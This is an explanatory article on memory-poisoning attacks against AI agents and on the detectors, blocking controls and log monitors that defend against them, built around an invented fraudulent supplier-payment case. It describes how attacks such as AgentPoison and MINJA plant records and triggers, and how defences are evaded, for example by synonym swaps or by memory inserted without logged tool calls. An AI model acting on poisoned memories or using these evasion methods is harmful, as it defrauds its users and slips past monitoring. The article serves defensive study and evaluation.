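# Detecting, blocking and tracing poisoned memory in AI agents: what each defence measures, where it acts and what it costs

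## What is poisoned agent memory, and at which points can a defender act?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model and software tools to carry out tasks such as reading email, searching databases, booking travel and sending payments. The model works only from the text it is given, and that text is lost when the session ends. Developers therefore give many agents a memory, which is text or records that the agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. A memory can hold a user's preferences, facts about customers and suppliers, or accounts of how earlier tasks went.

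Memory poisoning means getting a false or malicious record into an agent's memory so that it steers what the agent does later. There are three kinds of defence. A detector scores or flags a memory, or a whole session, before harm occurs. A blocking control refuses, removes or disarms a memory before the agent uses it. An attribution tool traces a harmful action back to the stored memory that caused it. Where each can act depends on how the agent writes and reads its memory.

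### How a record gets in and comes out again

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, reduce the working of such an agent to a repeating cycle of retrieving, acting and writing. At the start of session $t$, a search runs over the memory that the previous session left behind:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's request, $M_{t-1}$ the memory as it stands, $\rho$ the search method and $c_t$ the records that come back. The software puts those records in front of the request, and the model plans and calls its tools with both in view. When the session is over, a second operation updates the memory:

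$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the session transcript, and $U$ is whatever the memory software does with it. The transcript contains the user's request, the agent's answers and every tool result, including every email, web page and document the agent opened. The input to $U$ therefore mixes text from strangers with text from the user.

$U$ varies widely between memory systems. The five open-source systems in MemoryDojo include one that keeps linked notes, one that builds a graph of entities and relations, and one that extracts short facts. After this step, a sentence from a document can remain word for word, as a paraphrase, in part, or not at all. Yang and colleagues use a language model to check the store after each attack and sort the result into those four classes. A defender who searches the store for the attacker's original wording would find only the word-for-word copies.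 Extraction can also change how certain a claim sounds. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user makes a claim in one session and the stored note sometimes expresses it more confidently than the user did.

That survey follows a memory through six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, forget and roll back. (Most of its authors work at MemTensor, a Shanghai company, and they disclose that they helped write several of the papers they review.) Software indexes, merges and compresses stored records, and discards some. If a merge turns a poisoned record into a general lesson, the lesson may rank higher in later searches and seem more authoritative than the record it came from.

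The last phase, deletion or a return to an earlier version, is difficult because summaries, index entries and copies may remain after an operator deletes the original record. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment on agents that distil reusable skills from their own past work. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Deleting everything derived from a record can also erase much of an agent's memory. In a test of a system called LinEra, forgetting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the software had summarised whole sessions, compared with 3.8% when it had processed four turns at a time.

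### Where prompt injection stops

Prompt injection is an older and better-known attack than memory poisoning. An attacker plants text that a model reads and treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, an email or a web page, and memory poisoning often begins this way. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misrepresents a user's preference so that the agent also sends outgoing invoices to an outsider's address. If the attack succeeds, an agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

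Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classifies attacks by how long they take to show. Some take effect within a single call to the model, some within one session, and some across sessions. Chu counts an attack as cross-session only if it involves writing to memory that outlasts the session. Among 116 papers published up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for cross-session attacks. MemoryDojo and MPBench now test them, and MPBench covers several routes into memory.

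Lin and colleagues point out that the opportunity for the attack ends before the harm begins, so a check on any single exchange cannot observe both. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher reports that among 2,614 simulated attack sequences, those that drifted slowly or waited for a trigger could go undetected by evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

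### A false account number, stored and then used three weeks later

In an invented example, a firm lets an assistant pay its suppliers. On 2 March the assistant opens a document that appears to come from Harrow Paper, a regular supplier. Its delivery terms include a bank account that does not belong to Harrow. The extraction step writes a record linking Harrow Paper to the new account number, and the session ends without a payment. On 23 March a genuine Harrow invoice arrives. The assistant searches its memory for the supplier, finds the record and sends £8,400 to the false account. In April Harrow asks why it has not been paid.

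A detector could raise an alarm on 2 March, just before the record enters the store, or on 23 March, between the search and the payment. If it scans the store, it could also raise one on any night in between. The detector only raises the alarm, so a person or another program still has to act on it.

A blocking control can act in more ways. It could refuse the record on 2 March, or hold it until someone in the finance department confirms the change. It could keep the record out of the search results. It could also let the assistant read the record but stop any account number in it from reaching the payment tool. The poisoned record would then remain in the store, but the firm would keep its money.

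An attribution tool is used in April, once the bad payment is known, to find which of the records that the assistant retrieved on 23 March changed the account. Finding that record will not recover the £8,400, but it can show the firm what to clean up and prevent another loss. These kinds of defence overlap. A program that quarantines whatever it flags both detects and blocks, so each false alarm withholds a record that the assistant may need.

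The tools also differ in what they watch, and the Harrow case looks quite different from each of four layers.

- **Content layer** (the text of a memory, or a numerical representation of that text). There is a short note about a supplier's bank details. Firms do change banks, and an honest notice would read much the same.
- **Session layer** (the sequence of tool calls during a task). On 23 March the assistant opens an invoice, searches its memory and creates a payment, exactly as it does every week. One argument is odd: the account differs from the one in all earlier payments to Harrow.
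- **Storage layer** (the records themselves, with their origins, signatures, versions and mutual consistency). The record came from an outside document, nobody in finance signed it, and it contradicts an older record for the same supplier. This is visible only if the store keeps provenance, a note of where each record came from and who or what wrote it.
- **Causal layer** (how behaviour changes when one memory is absent and all else stays fixed). An engineer runs the 23 March task again in a test environment without the record, and the payment goes to Harrow's real account. That is a counterfactual replay, and it is the most direct evidence of the four. It also costs an extra run, and it can mislead: if a second copy of the false number sits in a summary, removing the first changes nothing.

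### Attacks in the laboratory and attempts outside it

The Harrow document reaches memory through something the assistant reads, but two much-cited attacks take other routes. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can place a few records directly in the store, for instance because a third party hosts it. The attacker computes a short trigger phrase so that requests containing it tend to retrieve the planted records, while other requests get ordinary results. The agent then imitates the planted examples, which in one test made a driving agent stop suddenly.

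*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't require direct access to the memory store. The attacker sends queries as any user would, and these lead the agent to write misleading precedents into its own memory. When a victim later asks about the patient or product the attacker chose, the agent retrieves those precedents and answers about a different one. The attack requires either that all users share the memory or that the attacker can impersonate the victim.

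The best first-hand evidence of how common memory poisoning is in practice comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The prompts were usually delivered through a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a pre-filled request to summarise the page and remember the company favourably. All the senders were real businesses, and ready-made tools for building such buttons are free to download.

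Microsoft calls the technique widespread, which seems fair as a description of attempts. Its figures cover prompts and don't show how many assistants' memories changed. Microsoft also writes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier in Copilot, its own assistant.

Security vendors have also demonstrated such attacks. Forcepoint built a travel assistant that picked up hidden text from a web page, stored a fake booking provider as a fact and later recommended it, according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), describes a test by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, in which injected text altered the session summaries of an Amazon Bedrock agent and so carried instructions into later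 sessions. Chu lists a corrupted long-term memory among three "production incidents", but gives no organisation, date or source for it. None of these accounts documents a theft like the one from Harrow's customer. They do show that companies already try to write to other people's assistants for commercial gain, and that planting a false bank account would be a short technical step from there.

### What counts as a successful attack

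Studies usually report an attack's success rate (ASR), the share of trials that reach the attacker's goal. The rate varies widely depending on the stage at which a study places that goal. For the Harrow record, a study could count a success when the record enters the store, when a search returns it, or when the money leaves.

Dong and colleagues report that MINJA succeeded in 98.2% of attempts at writing to the agent's memory and 76.8% of attempts at changing the agent's reasoning for a victim. On one set of hospital records the gap was wider, at 95.6% against 57.0%. The healthcare agent began these tests with only four harmless records in memory, and the other two agents began with none. When the researchers raised the number of harmless queries around the attack from 25 to 100, on the same hospital records, success at writing fell from 100% to 82.2% and success at changing the agent's reasoning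 fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. An assistant in long use would have a far fuller memory. MemoryDojo therefore includes a set of tests in which each agent first takes in about 500 messages of ordinary conversation.

A success rate for one stage of an attack can be mistaken for the rate at another, as AgentPoison shows. Its abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, and Lin and colleagues repeat it in those terms, but the matching figure in the body of the paper is the 81.2% rate for retrieval. The paper reports a rate of 59.4% for the target action, counting only trials where retrieval succeeded, and 62.6% for the final harmful effect. Multiplying the rates for successive stages doesn't reliably give the rate for the whole attack. On the healthcare agent with one configuration of the LLaMA 3 model, retrieval succeeded in every trial and the target action followed in 21.5%, but the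 harmful effect occurred in 65.6%, so the last two measures must count partly different events.

An attack's success rate can be much higher when it counts only the trials where the poisoned record was retrieved. Lin and colleagues list the InjecMEM attack as succeeding in 76.6% of the trials where the search returned its record, but in 35.6% of all trials. This implies that the search returned the record in a little under half of all trials. Papers also define "retrieved" differently. Chen and colleagues require every record in the search result to be poisoned, whereas Yang and colleagues require at least one.

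Yang and colleagues also measure the final stage in two ways. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved in at least one later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it is achieved. If the assistant pays twenty invoices after 2 March and misdirects one, the whole run counts as a success for behavioural reach, but only one of its twenty tasks counts as a success for task-level reach. Both measures exclude the session in which the poison arrived, so that an ordinary prompt injection cannot inflate them.

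Detectors need other measures. Suppose the assistant's store holds ten records, two of them poisoned, and a detector ranks all ten by suspicion. The poisoned records rank first and fourth, and the operator has set the alarm to flag the top three. Separately, a tester attacks the assistant 20 times. A poisoned record enters the store in 18 trials, a later search returns it in 12, and a wrong payment follows in 6.

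| Metric | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of poisoned records that the detector flags | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless records that it flags | 2 of 8 = 25% |
| Precision | Share of flagged records that really are poisoned | 1 of 3 = 33% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random poisoned record ranks above a random harmless one; guessing scores 0.5 | 14 of 16 pairs = 0.875 |
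| AUPRC | Average precision over all recall levels; on a large set, guessing scores the share of poisoned records | (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75 |
| ASR | Share of attack trials that reach the goal | Writing 90%, retrieval 60%, payment 30% |

The values in the first three rows depend on the operator's alarm threshold. AUROC and AUPRC measure the ranking as a whole, so they don't change with the threshold. They are useful for comparing detectors but less useful for running one. The detector here has an AUROC of 0.875, yet two out of three alarms are false.

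Precision also depends on how rare poison is. Dong and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to flag any query that might carry a risk. On the hospital records, it flagged 123 of 135 malicious queries and 34 of 50 harmless ones, a recall of 91% with a false positive rate of 68%. On a second medical dataset, the same instruction gave nearly the same recall, 121 of 135, with only 3 false alarms in 50. Precision in the first test was 78%, but only because malicious queries outnumbered harmless ones by almost three to one. If one query in every hundred were malicious, about one in 75 alarms from the same detector at the same setting would be correct.

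## What can be detected from the content of a memory?

The GPT-4o filter that Dong and colleagues tried against MINJA is a content detector. It classifies a text without using any information about what the agent does later. Content detectors classify texts in four main ways.

Pattern rules match wording that attackers tend to use, such as an order to remember something for all future sessions. They take little compute. SENTINEL, the defence proposed in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), uses string matching and simple scores instead of a language model and adds less than a millisecond to each write. Pattern rules would find nothing to match in the false Harrow Paper record, which holds little more than a supplier's name and an account number.

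A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and ordinary text, then gives each new text a probability of being an attack. Many available classifiers were trained on prompt injections. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections, and two Prompt-Guard models flagged 19% and 13%. The paper also found that Prompt-Guard-2 confidently classified real attacks as harmless. On one set of harmful indirect injections, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.907 on the attacks alone, but only 0.062 over attacks and harmless text together.

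A language-model judge receives a candidate memory along with instructions for assessing it. The judge can consider what the memory means, but an attacker may have written instructions to the judge into the memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) therefore uses two judges. The first scores a memory's potential for harm and several other qualities, and a fixed formula rejects memories with low scores. The second checks those scores for signs that the memory manipulated the first judge.

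The last method works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Many agents already search their memory by comparing embeddings this way. An anomaly detector uses the same numbers to look for records whose embeddings lie in unusual positions.

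### How MEMSAD scores a record

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, starts from a constraint on the attacker. A poisoned record does nothing unless a search returns it, so it has to lie close to the requests that the attacker wants to affect. MEMSAD keeps a rolling list $H$ of past requests and scores each candidate record $c$ before it enters the store:

$$s(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H}\cos(E(c),E(q)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname*{mean}_{q \in H}\cos(E(c),E(q))$$

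Here $E$ is the embedding. The first term is high when the record closely matches one past request, and the second is high when it is fairly close to many. The operator scores some trusted records (50 in the main test) and sets the threshold at their mean score plus two standard deviations. MEMSAD rejects any candidate that scores above the threshold, and the check takes about a millisecond.

Gowda proves that if a detector uses only the first half of the score, any small shift in the embedding that lowers the score also makes the record less similar to the request it targets, which weakens the retrieval that the attack needs. The full score keeps this property only under a further assumption. The proof also covers only gradual shifts, while replacing a word shifts the embedding abruptly. When Gowda replaced a few words with synonyms, 80% to 100% of poisoned records escaped detection with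 no loss of retrieval. This is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, in which MEMSAD still caught every AgentPoison record and 80% of MINJA's after synonym replacement.

The main test used a store of 1,000 synthetic records and three attacks: AgentPoison with 5 poisoned records, MINJA with 10, and InjecMEM with 15. InjecMEM needs only one interaction with the agent. Gowda compared MEMSAD to pattern rules, a check against 16 fixed probe queries, and a watermark. The watermark is a hidden statistical mark that the software puts into every legitimate record so that it can reject unmarked ones.

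| Defence | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pattern rules | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Fixed probe queries | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Combination | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The combined defence's perfect scores in the bottom row are the paper's main result, but they are doubtful. Gowda explains in an appendix that the combination raises an alarm whenever the watermark, MEMSAD or the probe queries do. He attributes the perfect score on MINJA to MEMSAD, because the agent stores MINJA's records automatically and they bypass the watermark. But MEMSAD caught only 40% of those records, and the table contradicts the appendix by giving the watermark a score of 100% on MINJA. If the watermark does fail against MINJA, MEMSAD and the probe queries could together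 catch at most 47%.

### A good ranking and a weak alarm

MEMSAD's AUROC against MINJA was 0.914, yet it caught only 4 of the 10 poisoned records. An invented example shows how both can be true. Ten harmless records score 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.34, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.42. Their mean is 0.30 and their standard deviation is 0.08, so a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is 0.46. Five poisoned records score 0.36, 0.41, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.50. The poisoned record scores higher in 46 of the 50 possible pairs of one poisoned and one harmless record, so the AUROC is 0.92. But only two of the five poisoned records score above the threshold, so the detector misses the other three.

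| Threshold | Poisoned records caught | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.39 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 10 |

The AUROC is the same in every row, but which records are flagged depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.425 would also have flagged no harmless records and would have caught three of the five poisoned ones, but the two-standard-deviation rule set it higher.

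MEMSAD's real figures follow the same pattern. If the harmless and poisoned scores both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.914 places the average poisoned score $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.914) = 1.93$ standard deviations above the average harmless one, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The threshold is 2 standard deviations above the harmless average, slightly higher than the average poisoned score, so the detector should catch about 47% of the poisoned memories. For InjecMEM, with an AUROC of 0.816, the same calculation predicts 23%, and the measured rate was 20%.

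Ten records give only a rough estimate, since four catches in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Gowda also reports rates of 80% in a test with five MINJA records and 100% in one with a smaller store.

A method that is better at ranking poisoned records above harmless ones can still catch fewer of them at its chosen threshold. Gowda compared MEMSAD with Energy Score, a general method for spotting unusual inputs. Against MINJA, Energy Score had the higher AUROC, 0.969, but at its own threshold it caught only 20% of the poisoned records, while MEMSAD caught 80% in the same test. A third method, Mahalanobis distance, caught all of them but also flagged 96.4% of the harmless records.

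An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors under this condition, setting thresholds on separate calibration data and keeping them fixed during the final test. A threshold picked from the test results would show how well a detector ranks inputs, but no operator could have chosen it in advance.

### Which past requests the detector has seen

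In the main table, MEMSAD detected none of AgentPoison's records because of the requests in $H$, its list of past requests. AgentPoison's records have a cosine similarity of about 0.78 to requests that contain the attacker's trigger phrase, but only about 0.45 to ordinary requests. If $H$ holds only ordinary requests, the planted records look only slightly unusual. MEMSAD's AUROC was 0.870, but none of the five planted records crossed the detection threshold.

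When Gowda calibrated MEMSAD with requests that contained the trigger, it caught every AgentPoison record and flagged nothing harmless. A defender could do the same only after someone had used the trigger, or after learning it some other way. AgentPoison's attacker chooses the trigger phrase and plants the records before using it, so when the records are written to memory, the defender would normally have only ordinary requests to calibrate with. Rescanning the memory store after triggered requests have arrived would give MEMSAD a better chance of catching the records.

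The threshold also depends on the choice of requests. With requests that matched the agent's subject area, MEMSAD flagged 9% of harmless records in the AgentPoison test and 14% in the MINJA test, compared with zero in the main table. When only half the requests matched, it flagged 37% in both. With random requests, or requests from another field, it flagged more than 95%. The AUROC for MINJA stayed at 0.914 throughout, so it doesn't show when MEMSAD raises too many false alarms to be useful.

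### MemShield reads the batch

MEMSAD judges one record at a time. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, examine the batch of four records that a search returns, just before the agent uses it. The first of their two detectors ignores the text and reads metadata, namely who wrote each record, when, and in which session or context. It computes three numbers:

- the share of record pairs written close together in time
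- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records
- the largest share of records with the same context tag

MemShield combines its measurements of a batch of records into a single score and flags the batch if the score exceeds a threshold, set so that 95% of clean batches stay below it. In the paper's example, one writer added three of the four records within four seconds, in one session. The fourth was an older encyclopedia entry. Three of the six pairs were close in time (0.50), there were two writers for four records (0.50), and three records shared a tag (0.75). The combined score was 0.91 against a threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flagged the batch without calling a language model.

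If the first detector flags nothing in the metadata, the second prompts a language model to judge whether each record is malicious. The batch's score is the highest probability of a "yes" among its records.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of language model, search method and dataset. On average, the judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches. The metadata detector alone caught 99%, and so did the two together, so the judge added no measurable recall in these tests. MemShield also made 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that judges every record. However, two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the metadata detector handled nearly all of those without a judge call. The published algorithm sends every batch that the metadata detector doesn't flag to the judge, so an agent with mostly clean traffic would save very few calls.

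The metadata detector can detect only coordinated attacks. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude cases in which only one retrieved record is poisoned, as is the case with the Harrow record. Recall was 73% with two poisoned records and 100% with four or more. It fell to 73% when attackers disguised the writers, 87% when they disguised the timing, and 47% when they disguised all three of the detector's signals.

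### What a bound on false positives promises

The threshold for MemShield's judge comes from conformal calibration, a method that turns any score into an alarm with a known limit on its false positive rate. *IDEA* (2026), which applies it to agents that operate screens, sets out the procedure. The operator scores $n$ clean cases that played no part in building the detector, sorts the scores from low to high, and sets the threshold at position

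$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate the operator will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 clean cases and $\alpha$ at 5%, this is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 clean scores. If a new clean case arises in the same way as those 30, each of the 31 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore sets off the alarm with a probability of at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

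This bound is called finite-sample because it holds with only 30 cases. It also doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution. Deshmukh and colleagues use a looser version, $\alpha + 1/(N+1)$, which is about 8.2% for their $N = 30$ clean cases.

A small calibration set cannot support a much stronger guarantee. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which studies text that models have memorised from their training data, puts the lowest rate such a threshold can guarantee at around one divided by the number of reference cases. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would take 999 clean cases.

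The main assumption is exchangeability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the calibration cases and the new clean case must arise in the same way, with none in a special position. An agent's memory can easily break this condition. If Harrow's customer starts buying from abroad, clean new notes about foreign banks may look nothing like the old ones, and the false positive rate can rise above the limit.

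The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 30 can give a higher false-alarm rate. It covers only a single new case, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) points out that reusing one calibration set on a stream of cases gives no guarantee for the stream as a whole. Even at a rate of 3.2%, 1,000 clean searches would produce about 32 false alarms.

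The bound also does not guarantee that the detector will catch anything. With Mistral-7B, Deshmukh and colleagues found that the judge gave probabilities close to 1 so often that the threshold rose to 1.0. No score could exceed that, so the judge never raised an alarm. This kept it within its false positive limit, but its recall was zero.

In the *MemShield* abstract, Deshmukh and Das describe their results as within the 8.2% bound, but the full system's average false positive rate was 9.6%, and 23 of the 48 combinations exceeded 10%. The bound covers only the judge, and the metadata detector adds its own false alarms. Each combination was tested on only 30 clean batches, so a single false alarm moves its rate by more than three points.

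### Poison that reads like an ordinary fact

Gowda also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For each of the three attacks, the model caught all 20 poisoned records and flagged none of 50 harmless ones, taking about 1.2 seconds per record. Gowda attributes the perfect result to the test data, in which the poisoned records contained explicit commands. Poisoned records can also state false facts without containing any command.

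*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The cases cover files, email, calendars, web pages and other sources. In each attack case, the agent carries out a task that involves a poisoned document or message. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction, in any wording. If it does, the agent receives a related request in a new session to test whether it acts on the instruction.

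Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with a single language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The poison entered memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES, which saves information more freely. For false statements presented as facts or policies, the rates were 8% on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Other models might give quite different rates.

The benchmark separates "strong-signal" attacks from "weak-signal" ones. The text of a strong-signal attack contains a visible pattern, such as a command to save something or a claim repeated many times. Weak-signal attacks include false facts and invented accounts of successful past tasks. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on both kinds, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning.

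| Filter | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74% | 42% | 3% |

These rates come from the filters' own models, so using only one agent model is less of a limitation here. But a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, generated all the test cases. Every filter did worse on the weak-signal attacks, and even the best missed more than half of them.

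After retraining, CommandSans's false positive rate fell from 45% to 9% and its recall rose, so Dash and colleagues understate its gains when they conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. In their table, PromptArmor flagged 43% of weak-signal poison and 1% of legitimate content. A filter that could not tell the two apart would flag both at the same rate, which suggests that these cases can be distinguished at the input, although the paper says they cannot. Several of the published examples mention an unfamiliar web address or a skipped login check, which a careful reader might well question. A harder test would pair each false fact with a true one in nearly the same words.

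### The same words, true or false

Suppose Harrow Paper really had changed banks. Its honest notice and the forged one could be identical except for the digits, and no one could tell from the digits which account was false. A detector that uses only the text must give identical texts identical scores. If attackers wrote exactly as honest people do, every threshold would flag the same share of honest and poisoned text, and the AUROC would be 0.5. More generally, a detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between honest and poisoned text. This distance ranges from 0, when the two follow the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap.

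*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves a limit on programs that must decide from text alone whether a summarised record has a legitimate origin. Summarising makes this harder because it can remove signs of where a claim came from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), six language models turned outside text into memories. On one benchmark, 96% to 100% of these memories read as though they came from the user's own history, and a prompt filter then did no better than no defence. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proves that neither a record's content nor its chain of derivation is enough to defend against an attacker who can disguise an untrusted origin in this way.

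These results apply to detectors that are given only the text, or only a history that the attacker can rewrite. Detectors can also use other information. MemShield compares records with one another, and MEMSAD compares them with past requests. One judge tested in *MemPoison* (2026) receives the new record, a label for its source and a summary of the existing memory. Such a judge could detect that the new Harrow account conflicts with an older record, or that it came from an outside document.

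Even with the extra information, these defences still flag some honest memories and miss some poisoned ones. MEMSAD treats a memory as suspicious if it is close to past requests, but useful memories are close to them too. A true note about Harrow's account ought to match requests to pay Harrow. An honest supplier that sends three documents in one afternoon may produce the pattern that MemShield looks for. A real change of bank conflicts with the older record exactly as a forged one does, so someone would still have to call Harrow on the number already on file to check.

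## What can a session's record of actions reveal?

When a forged notice reads like an honest one, a defender can look at what the agent does after reading it. Agent software can log the tool name and time of every tool call. A monitor that uses only the tool names and their order doesn't need access to the text of memories or emails, and it works the same way whether the poison is a crude command or a plausible false fact.

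*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tests how well such a monitor can detect memory poisoning. Leong has corrected the study several times. In the September 2026 version, Leong concludes that the monitor is unfit for use as a standalone detector and withdraws earlier advice to use it as a first filter.

### The recall before the email

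In the attack Leong studies, an agent reads a document containing a false rule about where to send email, and stores the rule in memory. In a later session, a user asks for an ordinary business email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends it to an address outside an approved list. The agent has separate tools for listing the names of stored facts, recalling the value of one fact, drafting an email and sending it. Leong looks for a recall before a send as the signature of the attack.

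A successful attack must leave this signature if the agent can learn the attacker's address only by recalling it. The listing tool returns names without values, so the agent must call the recall tool before it can fill in the recipient, and the software logs that call. The same reasoning applies to Harrow Paper. If the assistant can get the false account number only through a logged memory search, that search must come before the payment.

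Leong ran eight tests with four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 32B. In all 289 successful attacks, the agent retrieved something from memory first. It looked up a fact by name before emailing in 101 attacks, searched memory by meaning before emailing in 76, and shared a document instead of sending an email in 112.

These attacks came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario tend to give the same result. Leong therefore counts scenarios instead of runs when working out how often an exception might occur. With no exceptions in $n$ scenarios, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is

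$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

The largest of the eight tests had successes in 33 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 10.4% on the rate of exceptions. The smallest had successes in 7, which gives a limit of 35%. Leong had set a target of 10% in advance, and no single test met it. Because the counts don't rule out exceptions, the claim rests mainly on the argument that the agent cannot use an address it doesn't have.

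That argument fails when the agent can get the address without recalling it from memory. In a related experiment, 7 of 40 successful attacks sent the email to an attacker's address other than the one planted for that scenario. Leong suspects that the model made up the address from its training data or picked it up from the shared set of addresses used in the tests.

The log also doesn't show whether the agent used what it recalled. In 12 of the same 40 attacks, the agent recalled facts before sending but had received the attacker's address by another route. Most of those recalls returned harmless facts, yet the order of events was the same as in a genuine memory attack.

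### When the framework supplies the memory

In many agents, the framework, which is the software around the model, searches the memory store when a request arrives and adds the results to the prompt. The agents in Dong and colleagues' MINJA attack work this way. The model can then read the attacker's address without making a tool call, so the log contains no record of the recall.

The two designs differ in whether the agent's access to memory produces a logged tool call, a property Leong calls retrieval observability. For each design, the table gives the share of successful attacks in which a logged retrieval came before the email.

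| Test | Agent calls a memory tool | Framework inserts the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning, GPT-4.1 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| Search by meaning, GPT-4o | 43 of 43 | 0 of 20 |
| MINJA-style attack, GPT-4.1 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 141 |

The first two rows are zero because Leong removed the memory tools in the second version of the test, so no recall could appear. The attack still succeeded without a recall in 33 of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 and in 20 of 40 with GPT-4o.

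In the MINJA-style test, the agent kept its memory tools and could have saved the address and read it back, but it never did so in the 141 successful attacks. This is stronger evidence, but the successes with silent insertion came from nine distinct scenarios, one short of the minimum Leong had set in advance. The prompts in the two versions also differed, because only the agents in the first were reminded to search memory.

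Leong first thought the signature was missing because an agent with the address already in its prompt would not need to look it up. A later experiment contradicted this. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved the rule from the memory store in all 108 sessions when it was in both the store and the prompt, and in none of 108 when it was only in the prompt. GPT-4.1 gave the same counts. The signature disappears because the store has nothing to return, so an agent whose store also holds the memory may still leave the signature even if the framework inserts that memory into the prompt.

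Every prompt in that experiment told the agent to check its memory, so the result may not hold for agents without that instruction. The GPT-4.1 counts are also less certain because the model requested several tool calls at once in 140 of its 324 sessions. The log lists these calls one after another, but the model may have written the email before it received the recalled value.

Silent insertion doesn't always remove every trace. In one experiment, 28 successful attacks left no recall in the log, but in 24 of them the agent saved something to memory before sending the email. Leong reran the experiment with fuller logging and found that the saved text was the attacker's instruction in all 37 cases where a save came before the email. A monitor could therefore look for a save followed by a send, but this pattern also appeared in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. It was absent from the 53 successful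 attacks in the first two rows of the table, where the agent neither read nor wrote memory through a tool.

These limits apply to monitors that read tool calls. A content detector such as Gowda's MEMSAD scores the memory record itself, which it can do even when the framework inserts memories without a tool call.

### What the AUROC of 0.99 compared

Leong also trained a classifier to recognise attacks from the log, using 19 features that included the number of recalls, the first tool called and whether a recall came before a send. With an AUROC of 0.990, it appears to detect poisoned agents almost perfectly.

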